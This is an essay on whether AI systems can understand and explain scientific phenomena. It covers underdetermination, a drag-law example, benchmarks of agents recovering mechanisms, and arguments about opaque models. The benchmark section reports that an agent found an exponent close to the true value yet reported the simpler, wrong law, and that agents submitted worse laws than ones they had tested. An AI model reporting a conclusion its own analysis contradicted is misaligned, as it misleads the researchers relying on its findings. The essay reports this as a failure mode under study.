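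People can feel that they understand something better than they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices work, the participants rated their own understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures, perhaps because people seldom have to produce a full explanation, which would reveal the gaps in their understanding. When an AI system supplies a finished explanation, people have one less chance to discover those gaps.

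Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied this idea to research in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn that scientists who use AI may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do. Scientists may also believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or that the tools have no standpoint. The article is an argument, not an experiment, so it does not show how common these illusions are. But the concern about narrow exploration applies to an agent that tests its ideas in a weather model, because the agent can only test causes that the model represents. Researchers can correct an inflated sense of their own understanding with the method Rozenblit and Keil used, by writing out the mechanism themselves, link by link, and answering what-if questions before they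 see the AI system's answers.

The table sets the accounts side by side.

| Account | Must the explanation be true? | What else does understanding require? | Who can have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Yes, in every premise | Derivation from laws and conditions; a feeling of familiarity is irrelevant | They analyse the argument, not the person |
| Strevens, Khalifa | Yes, about the causes that matter | A grasp of the explanation; for Khalifa, comparison with rivals improves it | Anyone who can grasp it |
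| De Regt | No, but it must be consistent and fit the evidence | A theory whose consequences one can see without full calculation | Scientists with the right skills |
| Elgin, Potochnik | No, if the falsehoods are harmless for the purpose | A model that brings out what matters | People, whose limited minds need such models |
| Barman and colleagues | No, but it must be consistent and fit the evidence | Correct answers to what, why and what-if questions | Humans and machines |
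| Krenn and colleagues | They leave this open | Use of a theory's consequences in a new context, or success in teaching an expert | Humans, and in principle machines |
| Freeborn | Not entirely, but the internal model must track real regularities | Predictions derived from the model and not memorised; no causal mechanism needed | Humans and machines |
| Queloz and Beckmann | The internal processes must be sound | Reliable use of those processes, which must control the answer | Language models, in some respects and not others |
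| Heidari and Mohseni | It must withstand checking | A community that can explain and contest the claim and keep its skills | Human communities, for the aim of science |
| Ting and colleagues | No, idealizations can help | Skill in reaching scientific aims, and the ability to communicate | Human researchers, with AI as an aid |

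## Can an AI predict correctly and still have the wrong mechanism?

An AI can predict correctly and still have the wrong mechanism, because different mechanisms sometimes give nearly the same predictions under the tested conditions. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. For example, the two accounts of how cold pools trigger new storms both lead a forecaster to watch the edge of the pool. A successful prediction therefore supports a mechanism only over alternatives that would have given a different prediction.

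### Two laws for a slowing ball

Suppose, as an invented example, that a ball moves through a fluid and drag slows it down. Its deceleration a really follows a power of its speed v, but an AI system proposes that the deceleration is simply proportional to the speed:

true law: a = 4 (v/10)^1.6

proposed law: a = 4 (v/10)

Speeds are in metres per second and decelerations in metres per second squared. At speed v, the true deceleration is (v/10)^0.6 times the proposed one, so the two laws agree exactly at 10 m/s and differ by about 6 per cent at 9 and 11 m/s. At 40 m/s, the true deceleration is 2.3 times the proposed one.

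A test would normally compare speeds over time. If the ball starts at speed v₀, the laws give

true law: v = 10 [(v₀/10)^(−0.6) + 0.24 t]^(−5/3)

proposed law: v = v₀ e^(−0.4 t)

| Test | True law | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 0.2 seconds after starting at 11 m/s | 10.13 m/s | 10.15 m/s |
| Time to slow from 11 to 9 m/s | 0.504 s | 0.502 s |
| Speed 1 second after starting at 40 m/s | 19.2 m/s | 26.8 m/s |
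| Time to slow from 40 to 10 m/s | 2.35 s | 3.47 s |

Between 11 and 9 m/s, the two predicted speeds differ by at most 0.03 m/s, so anyone whose instrument is accurate to 0.1 m/s would accept the proposed law. Testing the law on a held-back half of the measurements would not help, because they come from the same range of speeds, but one launch at 40 m/s would show whether the law is right.

When the measurements are indecisive, the choice depends on what the investigator expected beforehand. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, writes this with Bayes' rule. Let F be the familiar law, T an unfamiliar one and D the data. Then

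log [P(T | D) / P(F | D)] = log [P(D | T) / P(D | F)] + log [P(T) / P(F)].

The left side compares the probabilities of the two laws after the data are in. The first term on the right measures how strongly the data favour T, and the last term compares how probable the two laws seemed beforehand. If someone initially thinks proportional drag is a hundred times as likely as the power law, the data must favour the power law by more than a hundred to one to make it the more probable law. Measurements between 9 and 11 m/s favour neither law by much, so the familiar law, proportional drag, remains more probable.

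Some quantities cannot be determined from a single system, however widely one varies its conditions. Suppose the force between two bodies depends only on the product of their charges. If the product is 6, the charges may be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, and the pair moves the same way in either case. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a way to build test problems on this principle. In one version, AI agents see a single pair of bodies. In the other, they see several pairs that obey the same law with different charges, so the product varies and no single constant fits them all. A calculation before any agent starts confirms which quantities the data can determine. The agents that see several pairs are also told that the bodies differ in some unobserved property, so this hint could account for part of any improvement.

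Interventions can distinguish many mechanisms that passive observation cannot. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps several candidate models and looks for an experiment for which they predict different results. In the drag example, that would be the fast launch. But Murphy scores the system on its predictions for new experiments, not on whether it has found the true mechanism, because models with different hidden parts can make the same predictions even under intervention.

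A mechanism with unnecessary parts can also pass this kind of scoring. After 15 experiments on one simulated enzyme reaction, Murphy's system reported the true rate law multiplied by three extra factors, one each for a second substrate, the reaction product and acidity. None of these affects the rate in the true law. The prediction error was 0.033, below the pass mark of 0.05.

A language model adds a further difficulty if it presents only one of the mechanisms that fit the data, because the reader cannot tell how many others also fit. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, warns that language models tend to narrow a large set of equally well-supported explanations.

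### Orbits without forces

In the drag example, the AI system wrote down its law, so anyone could see that it was wrong, but a neural network that only forecasts gives no law to inspect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested such a network indirectly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The transformer predicted paths well, even in solar systems absent from its training data.

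They then trained the network further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force on the planet. If the network's predictions already relied on something like force, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described those predictions across many solar systems. The formula did not resemble Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. Different samples of solar systems also gave different formulas.

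Their general test asks how a network fills in missing answers after training on a small, artificial task. It can be explained with the board game Othello, which they also studied. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that keeps track of the board should treat two such sequences alike, whatever the new task is, and should usually treat different boards differently. Let φ(x) be the board that results from the moves x, and m(x) the network's answer after training on a randomly chosen task. Vafa and colleagues measure

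P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)] and 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

Both numbers should be high. A network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The Othello networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, not by the board. This is enough to predict legal moves, but it loses information that other tasks depend on. Networks that did better on this test also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them for new tasks that depended on the board.

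The orbit result shows that a model can forecast accurately without learning a Newtonian mechanism, but it doesn't show whether transformers can learn one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the network received its data, and found that its design lacked three assumptions.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. The network learned some of the geometry, but when Liu and colleagues examined its internal representation of the bins, a circular orbit had broken up into four fuzzy clusters. Newton's force depends on distance, which one cannot calculate from such a representation. Using fewer bins produced a much better representation, and using continuous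 coordinates eliminated the problem.

But with continuous coordinates, small errors build up because the network feeds each prediction back in to make the next one. Vafa and colleagues had found that such coordinates worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With that change, continuous coordinates outperformed bins at every amount of data tested.

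The third assumption made the difference between Kepler and Newton. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on the very recent past. The law of motion for a planet at position r from the Sun is

d²r/dt² = −GM r / |r|³,

where G is the gravitational constant and M the Sun's mass. Over a short time step Δt, this becomes approximately

rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ − GM (Δt)² rₙ / |rₙ|³.

The last two positions are enough, and the final term contains the gravitational acceleration. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can instead fit an ellipse to the earlier points and continue the curve without using a force. Liu and colleagues found that networks given a long history did this. When they restricted the input to the last few positions, representations of the force appeared inside the network.

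This is a good answer to anyone who read the earlier result as a limit of transformers. It also strengthens the underdetermination argument, because a network can predict an orbit successfully with either method, and its design determined which one it learned. Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as simple and general, and the assumptions are much weaker than building in the law of gravity. But the researchers knew that Newton's law was the target and could recognise a force when it appeared, whereas someone studying an unexplained storm would not know how much past data to give the network. A mast that records only temperature and pressure misses most of the state of the atmosphere. Earlier readings may carry information about what it missed, so excluding them could make the model worse.

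### Agents that meet an altered law

Researchers invent worlds with slightly different physical laws so that language models can't just recall Newton's law. *NewtonBench* (2025), for example, contains 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics in which agents have to find altered laws by experimenting in simulations. Eleven language models showed a clear but fragile ability to find these laws.

Chauhan's benchmark, Synthetic Universes, scores prediction and mechanism separately. It pairs a familiar law with an altered version of it and gives an agent a table of observations with neutral variable names. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, could write and run Python programs. Chauhan scored prediction by running the agent's reported law on a later part of the same motion and on a motion with different starting conditions. The law passed if its error, relative to a fixed scale, was at most 0.10 on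 each. A separate program scored the mechanism by checking whether the reported law had the right mathematical form.

In 20 trials with altered laws, 8 passed the predictive test and 5 recovered the mechanism. Only 2 did both.

| System | Familiar law | Altered law | Predicted correctly | Recovered the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | proportional to speed | speed to the power 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
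| Gravity | distance to the power −2 | distance to the power −2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | proportional to stretch | stretch to the power 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | sine of the angle | sine of the angle, strengthened for wide swings | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two further systems | various | various | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The drag trials show the slowing-ball example in practice. In one of them, the agent fitted the exponent freely and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but then reported proportional drag because it was simpler. That law still passed, with an error of 0.023 on the continued motion and 0.084 on the new one. The 2026 benchmark paper *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports the same pattern more widely, with agents submitting worse laws than others they had evaluated along the way.

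A pass mark of 0.08 would have caught the wrong drag law, but not a pendulum trial in which the agent wrongly reported that the restoring pull is proportional to the angle and got errors of 0.002 and 0.007. In that altered world, the sine weakens the pull at wide angles and the extra term strengthens it, so the two partly cancel. At a swing of 57 degrees, the true pull is only 18 per cent above a straight line extrapolated from small angles. Exposing the wrong law would require testing other swings rather than setting a stricter pass mark.

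The gravity trials failed in the opposite way. One agent noticed that the orbit's long axis slowly turned, which an exact inverse-square force from a single central body cannot cause. It estimated the exponent at 2.30. But only one of the five reported laws predicted the planet's later positions well enough. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the other numbers accumulated over many orbits. If the period is wrong by 1 per cent, the predicted position is off by a tenth of an orbit after ten orbits. Drag, by contrast, brings every ball towards rest, which hides differences between the laws.

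These results are preliminary, as Chauhan had attempted only 23 of the 60 planned runs. Only two of the completed runs used familiar laws, so we can't yet say that familiarity caused the failures. The agent might have done as badly on ordinary springs. Chauhan also had no results yet from a planned check of whether the observations could have distinguished each altered law from the familiar one. The scoring program could not read two of the 20 answers, and one of the remaining systems had a flaw that gave agents an unintended easy answer. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a wrong law can pass, and the drag and gravity trials supply several in each direction. The counts are too small to show how often either happens.

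### From the law to what lies beneath it

In Synthetic Universes, recovering the mechanism means finding the right formula for a force. That mechanism is still incomplete by the standard of Machamer, Darden and Craver, because the formula leaves out what produces the force. MechBench, a benchmark from a group at Tsinghua University, distinguishes the formula from the parts and processes that produce it. *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an account of the work by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, uses Kepler and Newton to explain the difference. An agent may find the formula that links a planet's orbit to its period and still be unable to give the planet's acceleration.

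The group took 16 kinds of mechanism from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altered them so that agents could not recite textbook answers. This produced 512 problems, with a further core set of 80 for detailed analysis. In each, the agent sees observations and some scientific background and has to give both the observable law and the hidden mechanism. The scoring program then uses the proposed mechanism to obtain an internal quantity that the law alone does not determine, such as the planet's acceleration. The group also searched for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations and removed the problems where it found them. Otherwise, an agent could lose marks for a mechanism that fits the evidence as well as the official one.

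On the core set, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35.00 per cent of the laws and 13.75 per cent of the mechanisms. The newer GPT-6 Astra recovered 72.50 per cent of the laws and 47.50 per cent of the mechanisms. Mechanism recovery more than tripled in one generation of models, so the low rate for GPT-5.6 Sol does not reflect a lasting limit. But when GPT-6 Astra got the law right, it still got the mechanism wrong 43 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

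Part of the gap arises because the agent does not find the correct law. When the group gave it that law, its mechanism score on the core set rose to 45.00 per cent, but it still failed on more than half of the problems.

The percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra also sometimes found the mechanism but not the law. Out of 80 problems, it found the law in 58, the mechanism in 38, and both in 33, which leaves five where it found only the mechanism. An agent might identify the parts correctly and then make a mistake in deriving the formula from them.

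The same group built SRHarness, software that helps agents find formulas by recording their candidates and the evidence for each. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it recovered 93.69 per cent of the formulas in a standard test, against 62.16 per cent for the best earlier method. When the group removed the scientific context and the meanings of the variables, the rate fell to 72.97 per cent. The model had therefore relied partly on recognising the kind of problem, though it could still find most of the formulas from the numbers alone. 机器之心 presents SRHarness and MechBench as successive steps, but the MechBench scores suggest that getting better at finding formulas will not automatically make models better at identifying mechanisms.

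### Explanations in words, tested by what they imply

Scientists usually propose mechanisms in words, so a program cannot run them. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) score such explanations by the answers they imply to what-if questions. Their benchmark, MechHypoBench, has 300 tasks based on mechanisms proposed in published papers from 14 scientific fields. Each task pairs one mechanism with an unrelated set of real measurements. The measurements supply realistic conditions, and the mechanism generates the outcomes. An AI agent analyses the data without seeing the mechanism and writes a hypothesis.

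A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reads the hypothesis without the data. For pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, it judges whether the hypothesis implies that the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same. The score is the share of pairs for which the implied direction is right. This design prevents the agent from answering with knowledge that its written explanation leaves out, a danger that follows from Queloz and Beckmann's view of language models.

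| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The true mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| A hypothesis from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The agents are best compared with the true mechanism stated in words, because the model that reads the hypotheses makes some errors of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23 points below the true mechanism on easy tasks and 34 points below it on hard ones. A task counts as hard when a simple method that considers one factor at a time gets most of the pairs wrong, so in hard tasks the effect of one factor depends on the others. On the hard tasks, most of the agents scored lower than a hypothesis written for another task. That comparison is slightly harsh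 on the agents, because Xie and colleagues gave missing or invalid answers, which made up between 11 and 86 of each agent's 300, the score for no hypothesis.

Xie and colleagues also investigated where the agents went wrong. Giving the agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions, with no new data, raised two agents' scores by 10 points. Having them keep structured notes of their own findings instead raised the scores by only about 2 points. The agents had apparently overlooked much of the relevant evidence, so it was missing from their notes. Even with the summaries, their scores stayed below the score obtained with the true mechanism described in words.

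MechHypoBench still measures prediction, though under changed conditions. On Woodward's account, that is what a test of causal explanation should measure. But the benchmark checks only the direction of each change, so a hypothesis with the wrong intermediate steps could pass if it predicted the right directions.

### Research problems without a known answer

Tests built on invented mechanisms are easy to score but may not resemble real research. For *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with experts to assemble 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, drawn from neuroscience, astrophysics, geophysics, plasma physics, chemistry and computer science. In one, the agent must find out why two models of ARC, a planned fusion reactor, agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two in the power the reactor would produce. Agents can run experiments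 in a simulator or a similar program. They submit an explanation, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of their experiments.

Geng and colleagues score the accuracy of the predictions separately from insight, which they assess with 306 yes-or-no questions. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for example, the questions cover whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when it is squeezed and when it is stretched. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, act as judges and also check whether the mechanism contradicts a basic assumption of the field.

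| | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic assumption (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

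GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly matched the human solutions in accuracy but scored far lower on insights. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors. The insight score rose by 9 points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose more than insight from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

The 40-point gap between humans and GPT-6 Astra on insights overstates the difference in ability by an unknown amount. Some of the questions draw on findings that scientists had already derived from their own mechanisms, so those mechanisms were bound to do well on them. An agent that found a different but equally valuable insight would get no credit, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Other questions came from open problems and the experts' suggestions, which explains why the human solutions did not score 100 per cent.

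Comparisons between agents avoid most of this problem because the questions don't favour any agent so obviously. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had identical accuracy, but their insight scores differed by 13 points. In astrophysics, five agents had accuracies between 67 and 70 per cent, while their insight scores ranged from 34 to 63 per cent. Across all the problems, the correlation between the accuracy and insight rankings was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When two agents worked on the same problem, the more accurate one had the lower insight score about 40 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence in EurekaBench that accuracy is a poor guide to insight.

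The time limit is another reason for caution. Each agent had four hours, one graphics processor and at most 1,000 steps per problem, whereas the human solutions are the current state of research in each field. Nobody knows how well human experts would do in four hours, or how well agents would do if they had four months. But the best agents approached human accuracy in those four hours, so the time limit alone does not explain why insight lagged so far behind. The agents' call counts ranged from 55 to 206 depending on the model, which suggests that they usually stopped before reaching the step limit.

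Some features of the benchmark favour the agents. Geng and colleagues blocked access to the original publications during the runs, but the models may have read them in training. The judges may also have been generous. A fusion expert rated Claude Fable 5.1's work on the ARC problem above the other submissions but compared it to that of a master's student. The judges could also use the simulator to work out what a mechanism implied. When they credited only the insights that the agent had stated and tested itself, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by nearly half, from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent.

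The experts who read the agents' logs found four recurring faults. Some agents based an explanation on a choice they had not justified. In a problem about how a worm navigates, for example, an agent picked certain neurons as its measure of behaviour without checking that they had that role. Other agents confused fitting with explaining. One adjusted the strength of the connections between neurons until the output matched the target, then presented the adjusted network as the mechanism. Agents also left doubts unresolved. Claude Fable 5.1 noted that one result in the ARC problem might come from a minimum value set in the program, but did not lower that value to check. Finally, GPT-6 Astra recorded how the plasma responded to changes in temperature and density but did not examine whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the reactor's performance. The experts also saw good practice,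 such as agents rejecting mechanisms that their own data contradicted.

These faults are failures to run an experiment that could have contradicted the explanation, and they do not look like a fixed inability. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems, the contribution of insights to its overall score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. The agent's weakness was therefore more in choosing the questions than in answering them, and scientists facing a new phenomenon do not have a list of questions to give it.

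### Why it matters that both failures occur

In the gravity trials, agents found the altered exponent but could not forecast the orbit. Finding the mechanism is therefore not simply a harder version of prediction that agents manage only after they can forecast, as the drag trials alone might suggest. A failed forecast does not prove that the mechanism is wrong, and a benchmark that ranked agents by forecasts alone would have put the wrong drag laws above the right gravity laws.

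However, the error in proportional drag is more fundamental than the gravity agents' error. The gravity agents lacked precision. A complete and deterministic mechanism with exact numbers would predict everything it generates, so better estimates of the remaining constants might have been enough. Better estimates would not have fixed proportional drag, because the form of the law was wrong. Fitting its constant more closely to the same range of speeds would only have made the mistake harder to see.

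Small errors grow in storms, as they do in the gravity case, so even a correct mechanism will often misplace an individual storm. A fairer test would compare the mechanism's predictions with many storms, or cover times too short for the errors to grow. But forecast skill averaged over ordinary summer days has the same weakness as the test between 9 and 11 m/s. Choosing between the two accounts of the cold pool's edge requires cases where their predictions differ, such as a gust front with no extra moisture along it.

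## Does it matter that the AI is itself a black box?

A black box is a system whose outputs people can use although nobody can follow how it reaches them. Large neural networks are black boxes because nobody can translate their billions of weights into steps of reasoning about storms, even though engineers can print out every weight. Their explanations may still be clear. If a language model proposes that a dry layer under summer clouds leads to more storms, meteorologists can understand the claim, work out what follows from it and test it, as they would if a colleague had suggested it.

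A network that only forecasts is a harder case because it gives people no explanation to read. Even a simple, fully documented algorithm can return an equation that nobody knows how to interpret.

### When the origin of an idea does not matter

Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, from the context of justification, in which they show that it holds. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses this distinction to argue that a result can be just as strong when an opaque network led scientists to it.

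His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by numbers that stay the same however one pulls the string about. Some of these numbers come from geometry and others, such as the "signature", from algebra. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably a connection to find. The team measured how strongly the prediction depended on each input and found that three mattered most. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, corrected it, and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of knots)

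|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³,

where σ is the signature, c a constant, and vol and inj two further geometric measurements. The proof does not mention the network. A bad network would have wasted the mathematicians' time, but it could not have made the theorem false.

Duede's other case is about predicting where aftershocks will occur. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists then searched through known physical quantities for any that resembled the network's forecasts. Three measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts, although none of the three was an input to the network. This case is less clear-cut than the knot case, because quantities that match the network's forecasts may not match real aftershocks. Duede replies that the evidence for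 the revised theory doesn't depend on the network, since the theory agrees with basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old one did.

The argument fails where the network's output is itself the finding. Duede's example is networks that predict protein shapes. If nobody has measured a protein's shape, the network is the only evidence for it. The network's past accuracy gives some support, but Duede thinks it usually falls short of what a scientific discipline demands. That judgment may be too strict for a system with thousands of successful predictions of the same kind, but it is fair where the new case differs from the old ones, and scientists often want predictions for such cases.

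An AI agent that runs a weather model can both propose hypotheses and supply evidence. Scientists can test its hypothesis about the dry layer without knowing how the agent arrived at it. But if the same language model examines the simulated storms and reports that the cold pools grew stronger, that report is evidence, and the model's opacity matters unless someone can recompute the result from the stored output. The origin of a hypothesis also matters when the system chose it because it fitted certain data, such as forty summers of readings, because the same data cannot then serve as an independent test.

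### Sullivan: the missing link to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), defends opaque models even where scientists use the model itself to understand something. She starts with a transparent model, Thomas Schelling's checkerboard with two kinds of coins, where a coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needed a majority of its neighbours to be of its own kind. It makes no difference whether the model is run with coins or on a computer. But the model showed only how segregation could arise. Explaining why real cities are segregated required evidence that people's preferences drive their moves, and researchers found limited evidence of this many years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

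Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, used hospital records to predict 78 medical conditions. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered. The third predicted from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it was right 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and the way people pose for dating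 profiles. Because these equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, Sullivan concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

The comparison shows that evidence about the world is necessary, but not that opacity is harmless, because it never varies the opacity. Sullivan's argument also requires some transparency. She accepts that a network would be useless for understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on tools that highlight which parts of a picture affected the answer. Such a tool can reveal, for example, that a program for telling wolves from dogs relies on snow in the background, in which case people discover the weak link to the world by examining the model.

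Whether it matters depends largely on how much understanding requires. Doctors can learn from the skin-cancer network that a certain pattern goes with cancer, but not why it does, and evidence that the network is reliable would not tell them why either. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without stating what produces the behaviour. On that reading, the skin-cancer network describes the link between the pattern and cancer well but does not explain it.

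### Creel and Rudin: reasons to look inside

Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that scientists, modellers and the public all need transparency. One of her reasons, which Duede quotes, is that transparency helps people detect artefacts, which are results that come from the program or the data rather than the world. She distinguishes three levels of transparency: knowing the general procedure a program follows, how its code carries out that procedure, and what happened in a particular run. Even the engineers of a neural network do not know its general procedure, because it comes from training.

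Cynthia Rudin went further in a 2019 article on high-stakes decisions, arguing that people should build interpretable models from the start rather than try to explain opaque ones afterwards. In her view, many explanation tools only summarise how a model's predictions vary with its inputs.

Sullivan disagrees with Creel and Rudin less than it seems, because she mainly asks whether a model can help people understand the world, while they also ask whether people can understand and trust the model. She later narrowed the remaining disagreement in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, where she argues that scientists need both more outside evidence and more transparency when an error would do more harm.

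A difference remains where outside evidence is hard to get. Forecasters can check a weather forecast the next day, but nobody can yet check a projection for 2080 against the actual climate. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office said in *Experts*, a collection of interviews for the website Carbon Brief (Tandon, 2026), that climate projections lie outside the observational record and that confidence in them rests on physical understanding. For claims like these, Sullivan's remedy will be unavailable for decades, and Creel and Rudin have the stronger argument.

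### Tracing an error to one part

Climate models are not fully transparent either. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, in *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, argue that scientists trust these models partly because they can sometimes trace a success or failure to a particular part. They distinguish three types of understanding of a model, which apply to physics-based models and AI alike:

- Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs, for example its error on a test.
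- Statistical understanding is being able to say which inputs its outputs depend on, and whether that dependence makes sense.
- Component-level understanding is being able to name the part of the model that causes an error or a success.

In one example from 1995, researchers found that atmosphere models implied that the ocean in the Southern Hemisphere carried heat partly northwards, away from the pole. They suspected the way the models represented clouds, because models were known to differ in how clouds affected sunlight and heat. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones and recalculated, the heat flowed towards the pole. In a more recent case, the American climate model CESM2 warmed too much in response to carbon dioxide and became unstable when modellers simulated the last ice age. The model behaved normally when they put back an older version of the part that handles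 tiny cloud particles, which led them to a mistake in how the new version set the number of particles.

Scientists have done the same with neural networks. One network that imitated a weather model broke down in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the fault to the Fourier transform, a mathematical step that treats a map as if its opposite edges joined. Because the Earth is a sphere, this caused errors near the poles. They replaced the step with a version made for spheres, and the network ran stably for at least about 100 days. Knowing which inputs mattered most is unlikely to have led them to this fix.

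A comparison of neural networks for storm clouds also bears on McNeall's point. Researchers gave one network built-in layers that force it to conserve energy and water, and left another unconstrained. The unconstrained network was more accurate in a climate like that of the training data, but the constrained one was more accurate in a climate four degrees warmer. A third network, which was only penalized during training for breaking the conservation laws, also did well in the warmer climate, so built-in layers are not the only way to get good results. Their advantage is that people know why the network conserves energy and water.

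O'Loughlin and colleagues admit that tracing errors has limits, because the parts of a climate model interact and their effects do not simply add up. Even so, they argue that separate components help make a model intelligible in de Regt's sense.

### Why explanation tools are not enough

After-the-fact explanation tools leave the network as it is and estimate which inputs influenced an output. One common tool, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a network outputs 6 when the sea is warm in both region A and region B, 2 when only A is warm, and 0 otherwise. Adding A's warmth raises the output by 2 if B is cool and by 6 if B is warm, so A's share is the average, 4. Adding B's warmth raises it by 0 if A is cool and by 4 if A is warm, so B's share is 2, and the two shares add up to the full 6.

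The shares correctly divide up what the network computed, but they do not show how it combined the two regions, and they are not evidence that warm water in B affects the real atmosphere. O'Loughlin and colleagues therefore hold that such tools give only statistical understanding. The tools can also contradict one another. In a study that O'Loughlin and colleagues cite, 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met conflicting explanations of the same model in their daily work. When asked how to settle such conflicts, they mostly either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite tool, or did not know what to do. Researchers have proposed tests for the tools, such as changing an input that a tool ranks as important and seeing whether the prediction changes. O'Loughlin and colleagues welcome these tests but point out that the tests, too, mostly compare inputs with outputs.

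These tools can still be useful. In the knot case, mathematicians used one to decide where to look, then established the result with a proof.

### Three equations for the North Atlantic

In October 2026 the University of Oxford announced that researchers had found equations for the slow changes of the North Atlantic climate. *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability* (MacLeod, 2026) quotes the journal's editors, who praised the work as a sign that machine learning can do more than act as a black box. *New insights into decadal climate variability in the North Atlantic* (Nicoll, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives the equations, which link three quantities. A is the warmth of the North Atlantic's surface compared with the world's oceans, N is the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland, and P is rainfall over the North Atlantic. Each is measured in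 standard deviations from its average.

The algorithm, called SINDy, first estimates how fast each quantity was changing in each month from 1950 to 2022. It then fits each quantity's rates with an equation built from ten possible terms: a constant, the three quantities, their squares and their products. A penalty removes terms that contribute little. The researchers obtained 344 different sets of equations by varying the penalty and resampling the data.

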